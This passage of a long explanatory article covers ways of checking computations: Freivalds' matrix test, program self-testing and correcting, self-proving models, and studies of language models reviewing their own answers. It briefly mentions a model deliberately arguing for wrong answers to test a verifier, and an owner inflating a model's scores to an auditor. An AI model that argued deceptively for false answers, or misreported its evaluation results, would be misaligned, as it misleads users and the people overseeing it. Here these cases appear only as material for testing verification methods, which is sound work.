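Matrix multiplication is the standard example. Multiplying two n × n matrices (grids of numbers) by the school method takes n³ multiplications. UC Davis' *Lecture 10* motivates checking with the example of Strassen's method, which needs only about n^2.81 steps but takes more complicated code, where bugs are more likely. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to test a claimed product S of two matrices A and B that is much faster than multiplying the matrices again. The tester picks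 a column r of random 0s and 1s, computes Br and then A(Br), and compares the result with Sr. If S is right, the two always agree, because A(Br) = (AB)r.

Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a faulty program returns 51 in place of 50. There are four possible choices of r:

| r | A(Br) | Sr | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
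| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | error caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | error caught |

Two of the four choices catch the error, and for larger matrices at least half do. Let D = S − AB, the grid of errors, and suppose that the entry in row i and column j of D is a nonzero number d. The test misses the error only if every number in Dr is zero. The i-th number in Dr is d × r_j plus a sum that depends on the other entries of r. If r_j switches from 0 to 1 while those other entries stay fixed, the i-th number changes by d, so it cannot be zero both times. All possible columns r can be paired this way, and at least one in each pair catches the error.

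One trial therefore misses an error with probability at most 1/2, and 20 independent trials all miss it with probability at most 1/2^20, less than one in a million. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, the 20 trials take at most about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the school method. In the UC Davis lecture, the entries of r are drawn from the real numbers between 0 and 1, so a single trial catches almost every error.

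The guarantee requires only that the program commit to S before the tester picks r. If the program could predict that r would be (1, 0), it could put any error in the second column undetected.

### Questioning the suspect program

Unlike Freivalds' test, Blum and Kannan's checker for graph isomorphism runs the suspect program again and relies on its answers. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. When Blum and Kannan wrote, nobody knew a way to test this that was fast on all graphs. Suppose a user has given two graphs, G and H, to a program P that is meant to decide whether any two graphs are isomorphic.

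If P answers "isomorphic", the checker uses P to find the renaming. It marks one point of G and one point of H in the same way, for instance by attaching a distinctive cluster of extra points to each, and runs P to test whether the marked graphs are still isomorphic. If P answers no, the checker tries the next point of H. If P answers yes, the checker keeps the pair and moves on to another point of G. For graphs with n points, this takes at most n² runs of P. The checker then compares the two graphs line by line under the renaming. If P rejects every available point of H at some step, or the renaming fails the comparison, P's answers are inconsistent and the checker reports a bug. A false "isomorphic" can never pass, because no renaming makes two non-isomorphic graphs match.

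"Not isomorphic" is harder, because it is a claim that no renaming exists, and nobody knows a short proof that works for every such claim. Here the checker runs a blind test:

1. It tosses a coin and picks G for heads or H for tails.
2. It renames the points of the chosen graph at random and calls the result K.
3. It asks P whether G and K are isomorphic, without revealing the coin.

P should answer yes after heads and, if its original claim was right, no after tails. But if G and H are isomorphic, a random renaming of one looks exactly like a random renaming of the other. K then contains no information about the coin, so P has only a 50% chance of matching it in each round. Twenty rounds expose a false "not isomorphic" with probability above 99.9999%. This holds even if P has unlimited computing power and a copy of the checker's code, as long as it has no access to the coin flips.

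All the graph checker's evidence comes from the program it is checking, just as Roxanne's evidence about her fuel gauge came from the gauge itself. But if the program is wrong about G and H, it cannot reliably give consistent answers to the checker's queries.

### Correcting a program with its own answers

Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld went further and used a faulty program to compute correct answers. MIT's *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions* distinguishes self-testing, which establishes that a program is correct on most inputs, from self-correcting, which turns such a program into one that is correct on every input with high probability. Both work for certain classes of functions. The simplest is the class of linear functions, where f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all x and y.

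To find f(x), the corrector picks a random r and outputs

P(x + r) − P(r).

If P is right at both points, P(x + r) − P(r) equals f(x), because f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). Suppose f multiplies a digit from 0 to 9 by 3 and keeps the last digit of the result, and sums are also reduced to their last digit. P is right everywhere except at 4, where it returns 9 instead of 2. With r = 5, the corrector computes P(9) − P(5) = 7 − 5 = 2, the right value of f(4), without running P on 4. Only r = 0 and r = 4 require running P on 4, so the other 8 of the 10 choices work.

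In general, if P is wrong on a share ε of inputs, the corrector is right with probability at least 1 − 2ε. This is because r and x + r, though not independent, are each equally likely to be any input, so P is wrong on each with probability ε. The corrector can repeat the calculation with new values of r and take the most common result. Running P again on the original input would not help, since P would return 9 for input 4 every time.

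The corrector works only if the program P is mostly right, which the self-test is meant to establish. The test picks random x and y and checks whether P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y), which takes three runs of P. Moshkovitz (2016) explains in *Lecture 16* that two runs would not be enough, because some functions are far from linear but still agree with some linear function at any two points.

A program can also pass this test and be wrong nearly everywhere. If P multiplies by 4 instead of 3, its answers are still consistent with one another. The tester therefore also has to check, at random points, a fact about the particular function, such as that f(x + 1) − f(x) is always 3. Kompella and Adleman's checker for modular exponentiation, the operation behind RSA encryption, does the same. It uses the rule that a^b × a^c = a^(b + c) to compare P's answers with one another, but it also checks directly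 that P returns a for a^1. Without this second check, a program that raised the wrong number to the power b could satisfy the rule every time.

### Models trained to prove their answers

The blind test for graphs comes from the theory of interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true. The verifier is an efficient program that asks questions, often random ones, and does not trust the answers. The system must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of every true claim, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it of a false one except with a small probability. Mori and Itoh note in *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers* that Blum and Kannan presented program checking as an application of these proofs. Debate between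 two AI systems is a related method with two provers.

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) uses a trained model as the prover. This "self-proving" model gives an answer and then has to prove it correct to a verifier that a person has written and shown to be sound. Soundness means that, for every input and every model, the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s. The model's verifiability, β, is an average over inputs, the share on which it gives an answer that the verifier accepts. The model must therefore be right on at least β − s of inputs.

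The researchers trained such models in two ways. In transcript learning, the model learns to predict, token by token, records of exchanges that ended with the verifier accepting. An ordinary algorithm can often produce these records. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model generates its own answers and proofs, the verifier judges them, and training makes the accepted ones more probable. A model whose attempts are never accepted learns nothing this way, so the researchers suggest starting with transcript learning.

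Their experiment used greatest common divisors. For 212 and 159 the answer is 53, and the proof is the pair of integers 1 and −1, since 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53. The verifier checks this equation and checks that 53 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 212 and 159 must also divide 1 × 212 − 1 × 159, so none can be larger than 53. A false answer of 1 would pass the division check but fail the equation check, because adding integer multiples of 212 and 159 always gives a multiple of 53. The two checks together reject every false answer, so s is zero for this verifier.

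The models were small (6.3 million parameters), and the numbers went up to 10,000. The researchers tested them on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none attempted |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The intermediate steps came from Euclid's algorithm for finding the greatest common divisor. Models trained on them also proved answers for pairs of numbers that needed more steps than the training examples included, so they had not simply learned to replay the algorithm. The run that used verifier feedback took a month and four days, while each run with intermediate steps took about 75 minutes.

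An accepted proof makes the answer certain, but a rejected proof is only weak evidence that the answer is wrong. The model trained on plain transcripts failed to prove 39.7% of its answers, and about 97% of those were correct. Its verifier gain is only 1.2 percentage points because 98.8% of its answers were already correct. With an accepted proof, however, the user knows that a particular answer is correct, which average accuracy cannot establish.

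The model supplies evidence, and a separate program with a proven guarantee checks it, so this is not self-verification despite the name. Each new task needs another such program, and in these experiments it also needed another model.

Amit and colleagues count reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common practice, as a later use of their second training method. In many of these applications, though, the verifier compares the model's final answer with an answer key, which exists for training problems but not for the question a user asks later. This training improves the model but doesn't give the user a proof that its answer is correct.

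*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) contrasts the hand-written verifiers of self-proving models with learned verifiers, which could handle tasks where nobody can write the verifier but do not come with proven soundness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses one model to find an answer and another to turn the solution into a form that a verifier can check, while keeping the same answer. Finding a correct answer and presenting it in a checkable form are separate abilities, as the greatest-common-divisor results also show.

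*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) applies interactive proofs to claims about a model's average behaviour, such as its accuracy. In the simplest version, an auditor picks a random sample of inputs, the model's owner reports a score for each, and the auditor rescores a few. To detect an exaggeration of size g, the auditor needs a sample proportional to 1/g², but the number of items to rescore is proportional only to 1/g. An owner who inflates the average by one percentage point must falsify about one score in 100, so a few hundred spot checks will probably find a false one. The procedure certifies the average but doesn't show whether any single answer is correct.

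### Reasoning without a known identity

All these checks depend on a known mathematical structure that relates the answer to other quantities. Matrix products obey A(Br) = (AB)r, renaming a graph preserves isomorphism, and a linear function's value at one point follows from its values at two others. The checker can use this structure to compute the same result in a different way. In Freivalds' test, this structure also makes errors easier to find, because one wrong entry among a million affects the outcome for at least half of all random columns.

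A random check can easily miss an error if it examines only one part of the output. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) considers an organiser who tests whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts by checking one of its J requirements at random. If there is a conflict, the check finds it with probability at least 1/J. With 200 requirements and a single conflict, 20 such checks find it only about 10% of the time. Twenty trials of Freivalds' test would almost certainly catch a single wrong number in a matrix product.

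For open-ended reasoning, there may not even be a list of requirements to check. No known equation relates the right explanation of one war to the right explanation of another war chosen at random. A user can still ask a language model the same question in different words, but the answers may match and still be wrong, as with the program that multiplies by 4.

A language model can also do the checking. *Networks of Networks* (2024) tested this with GPT-4o, which factored products of two three-digit primes only 3.7% of the time but judged proposed factorisations correctly 90.1% of the time. Having it judge up to ten attempts raised the success rate to 36.6%. On a broad exam, a similar arrangement with GPT-4 Turbo raised the score in abstract algebra from 72.1% to 80.8% and in formal logic from 68.3% to 77.0%. Scores in world religions and geography hardly changed. They had less room to rise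 because they were already high, but the college chemistry score also stayed at about 66%. The models are old, but checking helped most in subjects where a proposed answer can be worked through and least where one has to know a fact, which fits the theory.

A verifier can also learn from examples, and *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) proves a guarantee for this case. Its method starts from a finite list of candidate verifiers, discards those that contradict the training examples, and accepts a piece of reasoning only if all the remaining candidates accept it. If a perfect verifier is on the list, it is never discarded, so faulty reasoning never passes. The guarantee depends heavily on that assumption. The paper's bound on the number of training examples needed also grows in proportion to the length of the list, and a list covering all the possible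 settings of a large neural network would be astronomically long.

Zhang and colleagues keep the interactive form but have a person do the checking. The person questions a language model about parts of its argument and accepts the claim only after enough checks have passed. A check counts as evidence only if its chance of passing a false claim has a known upper limit that holds whatever the model replies. Whoever applies the method has to supply that limit. Adding checks gives more protection against false claims, but because reviewers make mistakes, it also lowers the guaranteed chance of accepting a true one. If a reviewer carries out each check correctly 98% of the time and the model always answers adequately, that chance is about 90% after five checks and 67% after 20.

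They also ran simulations on two sets of hard exam questions, in which a second language model replaced the reviewer. This verifier rejected most arguments that a model had deliberately made for wrong answers. In ordinary use, the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

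## Language models asked to find their own mistakes

When no known equation relates an answer to other quantities, the easiest way to check the answer is to ask the model that wrote it. In 2022 and 2023, several research groups reported that this improved answers. Later experiments traced much of the improvement to other causes, and researchers have since tried to find out when asking the model to check its own work helps.

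### Self-Refine

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used one language model, with a separate prompt for each step, to write a draft, give specific feedback on it, and rewrite it using that feedback. The loop runs up to four times. In one example, the draft is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N one by one. In its feedback, the model notes that this is slow and that the formula N(N + 1)/2 would be faster, and it then rewrites the program to use the formula.

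Across seven tasks, scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average. The share of GPT-4's dialogue responses that judges preferred rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, but its score on maths problems rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on the maths problems was that everything looked good in 94% of cases, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong, so it must have approved at least three-quarters of the wrong ones. When an outside source told the models whether an answer was wrong, the gain in maths exceeded 5 points.

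A model can make a reply friendlier or more detailed without finding a mistake in it, so large gains on tasks that reward those qualities are weak evidence that it can check its own reasoning. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) tested GPT-4 on hard exam problems. Its score fell from 35% to 33.9% when it critiqued its own solutions, and it failed to find the error in 46 of the 80 cases that the researchers inspected.

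### What happens without the answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, investigated the source of the reported gains in reasoning. Two earlier methods, one by Geunwoo Kim and colleagues and one by Noah Shinn and colleagues (Reflexion), had used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model reviewed only its wrong answers. Huang and colleagues repeated this procedure, then removed the key so that the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. They used school maths problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) and questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA).

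| Model and benchmark | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Reviews with answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

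GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 also did worse after reviewing their answers, with each of three wordings of the review prompt. Most of the tests used only 100 or 200 questions, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, but GPT-3.5's drop on CommonSenseQA is too large for that. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant to the question, so a prompt to look for problems pushes the model towards one of them.

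The results make more sense once repairs and damage are counted separately. Let p be the share of first answers that are correct, r the share of wrong answers that a review repairs, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. The review then changes accuracy by

(1 − p)r − ps.

Let p be the share of answers the model first gets right, r the share of wrong answers that a review corrects, and s the share of right answers that a review makes wrong. With the answer key, the model reviews only wrong answers, so s is zero and accuracy cannot fall. Without the key, a review raises accuracy only if r/s is greater than p/(1 − p), a threshold that rises with the model's initial accuracy. For a model that is right half the time, r must be larger than s. GPT-4 was right 95.5% of the time on GSM8K, so r had to be more than 21 times as large as s.

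Huang and colleagues also re-examined the task of writing text that includes a long list of given concepts, on which Madaan and colleagues had reported large gains. The review prompt had described the task more fully than the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same prompts, reviewing raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put fuller instructions in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8%, and reviewing lowered the score to 75.1%.

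### GPT-4 against a sound verifier

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, chose problems whose solutions a program can check without error:

- In Game of 24, the solver has to combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24.
- In graph colouring, the solver gives each point of a graph one of a few colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour.
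- In Blocksworld, the solver plans a series of moves that rearranges some blocks.
- Mystery Blocksworld is the same planning problem with its vocabulary disguised.

GPT-4 proposed a solution, and a separate prompt asked it to check and criticise that solution. If GPT-4 found fault, it used the criticism in its next attempt. The loop ended when GPT-4 approved a solution or after 15 rounds. In a second version, a sound external verifier replaced GPT-4 as the judge and reported only whether each solution was right. The researchers also tested GPT-4's verdicts on a larger set of proposed solutions, and the last two columns below show the results.

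| Task | Solved at first attempt | Solved with own critique | Solved with sound verifier | Correct solutions GPT-4 accepted | Wrong solutions GPT-4 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 79.3% | 10.4% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 4.2% | 6.5% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 84.5% | 18.6% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 2.9% | 0.5% |

In two of the tasks, the false acceptance rates in the last column are low because GPT-4 rejected almost everything. It accepted 4.2% of correct graph colourings and 6.5% of wrong ones, so its approval was no evidence that a colouring was correct. Its critiques mentioned lines that were not in the graph. Its verdicts were much better in Game of 24, where an approval multiplied the odds that a solution was correct by 7.6. But only 5% of its first attempts were correct, so about 70% of the first attempts it approved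 would still be wrong.

An earlier study of GPT-4 as a planner, *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), reported a far higher false acceptance rate of 84%, with GPT-4 approving 38 of 45 invalid plans. Unlike the later study, it counted only the last plan in each loop, and the loop usually stopped because GPT-4 had approved a plan. A verifier that accepts each wrong plan with probability 18.6%, independently of the others, will approve at least one of 15 wrong plans about 95% of the time. Repeating a check until it passes can therefore turn a moderate error rate per plan into a very high one per problem.

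Stechly and colleagues also tried leaving out the criticism and asking GPT-4 the same question up to 15 times, until the sound verifier accepted an answer. This solved 28% of the Game of 24 problems, 40% of the colourings, 68% of the Blocksworld problems and 9% of the disguised Blocksworld problems. They conclude that most of the benefit came from many guesses and a reliable verifier. Blocksworld is a partial exception, because a sound verifier that also identified the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%.

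They also doubted that language models benefit at all from checking a solution being easier than finding one. A program can easily check a proposed solution to a problem in NP, but a model that mostly retrieves familiar text may not carry out the check. GPT-4's colouring results fit this view, though newer models have done much better on similar problems.

### Reviews by newer models

In 2024 Ryo Kamoi and colleagues surveyed the research on self-correction. According to *Cross-Context Review*, they found no successful self-correction based on feedback from prompted models, except on tasks exceptionally suited to it. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) set out to identify such tasks. One was SAT, in which the solver assigns true or false to each variable in a logical formula so that the whole formula is true. Finding such values can be very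 hard, but checking them is simple. Another was a set of multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning.

The researchers asked five models to answer questions and then review their answers without outside help. The shares below come from the researchers' counts of how the answers changed.

| Model | SAT: wrong answers repaired | SAT: right answers spoiled | Exam: wrong answers repaired | Exam: right answers spoiled |
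|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 1% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 1% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro (3 Preview for SAT, 2.5 for the exam) | 100% | 0% | 16% | 27% |

On SAT, reviewing raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97% to 100%. The models almost never gave up a correct solution, which suggests that they could recognise one. Every model's accuracy also rose on the exam, but for a less encouraging reason. Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed to be guessing again more than checking, since it lost more than three-quarters of its right answers in the review. Its score still rose from 11.0% to 13.5% because it had few right answers to lose and many wrong ones to replace.

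Some of the gain on SAT may also come from a second attempt, since the study did not compare reviewing with spending the same effort on new answers. Even so, the results fit the argument that checking an answer can be easier than finding one. On a collection of reasoning tasks called BBEH, reviews helped more on the types of task that two other language models had rated as having easier answers to verify (correlation 0.65). In the word game Codenames, which has no single right answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

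### Models that check without being asked

In late 2024 and early 2025, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 made reasoning models widely known. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before the final answer. The text often contains phrases such as "Wait, let's re-evaluate", which many readers took as signs that the models were catching their own mistakes.

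In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how often eight reasoning models corrected their own answers on five sets of maths problems. They used another language model to find each possible answer in the reasoning, counted everything after the first one as reflection, and compared each answer with the next. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the text and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

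The 90% figure includes right answers that the model correctly confirmed, which a perfect checker would also leave unchanged. The small gain in accuracy is therefore better evidence that the checks rarely found errors. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where checking would have been more useful.

A training experiment in the same study helps explain why models that reflect a lot still do well. The researchers trained two ordinary models on worked solutions with different amounts of reflection. Models trained on solutions with six candidate answers scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on solutions with one. Of this gain, 3.75 points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. The models may have learned several routes to a solution from the reflections.

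The study could not count corrections a model made before its first answer. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) found that reasoning models sometimes recheck a step when nothing has visibly gone wrong. These rechecks made up 22–35% of their self-corrections and were rare in ordinary models. Many of the rechecked steps were correct, but no other kind of self-correction would catch an error that causes no visible contradiction.

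d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy at any point in the reasoning. They examined more than a million solutions by small models that they had trained by reinforcement learning. About 6.3% contained such a change, and those solutions were usually less accurate than the rest. This could partly be because models change course more often on hard problems. But the changes did not become reliably helpful even when the researchers looked only at cases where the model was uncertain. A cue from outside worked better. When the researchers asked a model to reconsider answers during which its next-token probabilities had been widely spread, accuracy on a maths benchmark rose by 8.41 points.

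*AhaPro* (2026) compares the first and final answers in more recent models' reasoning about rebus puzzles, in which pictures and letters stand for words or phrases.

| Model | First answer correct | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.1% | 5.9% | 0.0% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.5% | 11.9% | 0.0% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.8% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 19.4% |
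| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.2% | 4.0% | 4.1% | 42.8% |

Three of the four models never replaced a right answer with a wrong one, unlike in the prompted reviews of 2023. But all four left most of their errors uncorrected. Rebuses are a hard case for self-checking because there is no simple procedure for testing a proposed answer.

### The self-correction blind spot

As mentioned earlier, models often miss an error in their own text that they would correct in someone else's. To measure this in *Self-Correction Bench*, Ken Tsui inserted an error, such as "1 + 1 = 3", either into the user's message or into the model's own reply and let the model continue. The blind spot is

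1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the same error in the user's message).

On a set of trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error came from the user, so it could answer them correctly. When the error was in its own reply, it did so only 42.7% of the time, a blind spot of 57%. Across 14 open models, tested on both easy questions and longer maths solutions, the average blind spot was 64.5%.

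Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In most of the ordinary training sets he examined, at least half of the examples contained no words such as "Wait" or "However". Two sets of text written by reasoning models had medians of 30 and 170 such words per example. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these sets reduced its blind spot by 76%, even though the tests were mostly about maths and fewer than 2% of the examples were. Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot. In ordinary models, adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average.

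Labelling text as the model's or the user's also had a separate effect. Tsui compared Llama's activations when an error was in its own reply with those when the error was in the user's message. He then shifted the activations for the model's own errors towards the pattern for the user's errors, without changing any text. On one set of maths problems, this raised the share of right answers from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect.

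### Missing ability or missing cue

These experiments are the best support for the view that models can check their work but do not do so when given an ordinary prompt. Alternatively, the models may often be unable to recognise their mistakes, and the experiments may make the task easier than it is in practice.

Most of the errors in Tsui's tests came from someone other than the model, and a model can easily reject an error it would never make, such as "1 + 1 = 3". Tsui also took errors that small models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models then corrected only between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. These figures are a lower bound, because the models might have caught more with a different prompt, but they suggest that attributing natural errors to the user solves only a small part of the problem.

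The success of "Wait" needs a similar qualification. The benchmark adds the word only where there is an error, so the word gives the model some of the help that the answer key gave in the earlier studies. The result shows that a model can often find and repair a mistake after someone has raised a doubt, but not that it can tell when to raise one itself.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026) measured these abilities separately in four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters. The models solved maths problems and stated their confidence after each step. At the step where they first went wrong, each model's average confidence that the solution was still on track was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Confidence fell by at least 10 percentage points at only 8.7% of these steps in Llama and at no more than 1.6% in the other three models.

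Theron then changed the stated confidence at the wrong step and let the model continue. Writing 10% instead of 95% raised the share of correct solutions by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points, depending on the model. Making the same change after a correct step lowered that share by up to 22.8 points, so the models responded to doubt whether or not it was justified. These results suggest that models of this kind can only partly check their own reasoning, since they could often repair errors but seldom noticed them while writing.

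Language models may notice more of their mistakes once an answer is complete. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* found that Google's Gemma 3 27B, when asked to judge its answers to trivia questions, accepted 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones. Overall, 75.5% of its answers were right, compared with about 82% of those it accepted, a verifier gain of 6 points. Its rejections were much stronger evidence, because about 84% of the answers it rejected were wrong. Asking for a second answer after this check raised its accuracy to 79.2%.

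The researchers also found information in Gemma's activations that did not appear in its replies. The activations just after an answer, before any request to check it, predicted well which errors the model would later reject. They also predicted which changes to a wrong answer would make it right, but only somewhat better than chance, scoring 0.614 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gemma's stated confidence and token probabilities could not predict which changes would succeed. Gemma therefore has some ability that it does not use, but not enough to correct most errors.

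It is also unclear whether more capable models correct themselves more easily. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a more accurate DeepSeek model. It proposes that strong models avoid shallow, easily fixed mistakes, so their remaining mistakes are deeper. Three models are weak evidence for a general rule, and the rebus results do not fit it. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave far more correct first answers than Gemini 2.5 Flash and also corrected a slightly larger share of its errors.

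## Generating and checking inside one network

A model's replies do not show whether it generates and checks answers with the same parts of the network. The same weights compute every token, but they form thousands of components, and different components can matter for different tasks. Some researchers have traced the computation inside a model while it judges an answer. Others have trained a model on either generating or checking and measured the effect on the other task.

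### How a model recognises a solution in CountDown

In the arithmetic game CountDown, a player must combine three or four given numbers to reach a target, using each number at most once. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) chose this game for *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* because the target is in the prompt, so they could guess in advance how a model would check its attempts.

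The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion weights, by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for right answers and for following a set format. After training, the model always wrote one attempt after another and labelled each. Given the numbers 20, 14 and 40 and the target 28, it tried four combinations of adding and subtracting, wrote "(not 28)" after each, and then wrote "(this works)" after 40 × 14 / 20 = 28. Because the labels were fixed, the researchers knew exactly where each verdict began.

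A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called its hidden state. The list passes through a stack of layers (36 in this model), and each layer adds to it through two kinds of component:

- An attention head brings in information from earlier tokens. It calculates how much each of them matters for the current token and copies information across in those proportions.
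- A gated unit works on one token's hidden state. It measures how strongly a certain pattern is present and adds a fixed vector in proportion, which can make particular words more probable as the next token.

The researchers started from the verdict, training a probe, a simple classifier that reads hidden states, to predict whether the model was about to write "this works" or "not". The probe was usually more than 90% accurate from the first few layers onwards. They then looked for gated units whose vectors pointed in the same direction as the probe's. Some promoted words such as "success" and "correctly", and others promoted words, often Chinese, for "failed" or "not enough".

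Starting from the prompt, the researchers looked for attention heads that fetch the target number. When the model had reached a right answer, 33 of its 576 heads gave at least 10% of their attention to the target. On 300 puzzles that the model had solved, they switched these heads off whenever the model was due to give a verdict. It almost always failed to recognise its correct solution and kept trying new combinations. Switching off just three of the heads, all in the same layer, had nearly the same effect, and most of the "success" units became almost inactive. When the researchers switched off those units instead of the heads, "this" became less probable but usually remained the most probable word.

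The check therefore seems to compare the result the model has written with the target, and it does not redo the arithmetic. In one published example, the numbers were 3, 87 and 38, and the target was 46. The model's first attempt, 87 − 38 − 3, does equal 46, but the model calculated 113 and labelled the attempt "not 46". The check was right that 113 is not 46, but it relied on the generator's faulty arithmetic and so rejected a correct solution. When the researchers added the probe's direction to the hidden states, the model wrote 87 − 38 + 3 = 52 and wrongly announced that it had found the answer.

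These experiments show that the model needs certain heads to approve a solution. Those heads may also do other things, since the researchers switched them off only at the verdict, not while the model calculated. Switching off other sets of 8 to 17 heads could also disable the check, and Lee and colleagues do not claim to have found the whole mechanism. In the original Qwen model, before any training on CountDown, switching off heads that attend to the target also disabled checking, although switching off the three heads alone had a weaker effect. Reinforcement learning may therefore have concentrated a mechanism that already existed.

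A 14-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1, a more general reasoning model, was harder to disrupt. With 351 of its 1,920 heads switched off, it usually labelled a correct solution as wrong but then wrote "Wait" and corrected itself. Checking is also unusually easy in CountDown, because the model only has to compare two numbers in its context. A model judging a historical claim may have nothing in the prompt to compare it with.

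### A check that runs too early

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) compared generating and checking directly. They gave four small models statements such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples" and asked whether the reasoning was valid. All four models always predicted the right sum when completing the equation themselves. If only one of the two stated results was wrong, three of the models usually noticed, but Qwen2.5-1.5B did so less reliably. All four had great difficulty when the same wrong number appeared in both places, as in the Jane example. When tested on pairs of statements, one wrong and one right, Qwen2.5-1.5B judged both correctly in only 12% of pairs.

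The models were mostly checking whether the sum matched the final answer. The researchers found attention heads in the lower and middle layers that respond when the digits of the two numbers agree, and called them consistency heads. When they replaced the activity of six such heads with the same heads' activity on a statement whose numbers did not match, Qwen2.5-1.5B detected many more of the repeated errors.

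The correct sum could be read from the hidden states only in higher layers, after the check. To test whether this timing caused the failures, the researchers took the hidden state from layer 22 at the first digit of the stated sum and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. This made the correct sum available before the check and raised accuracy on repeated errors by about 81 percentage points.

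This case complicates the argument for separation. The models computed and checked with largely different components, but the check was weak because it tested only whether two numbers matched and did not use the correct result that the same network could compute. The study covers only small models and additions of two single-digit numbers, and the researchers inserted the errors, so it does not show how larger models check their own mistakes.

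### Reading errors from the computation

A developer with access to a model's internal computation can also look for signs of error there, without asking the model for a verdict. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, developed such a method at Meta, called Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV). They applied it to Llama 3.1 8B in four stages:

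1. They replace part of each layer with a transcoder, a substitute that imitates the original part but uses only a few of its many features at a time. This makes it easier to see what each feature does.
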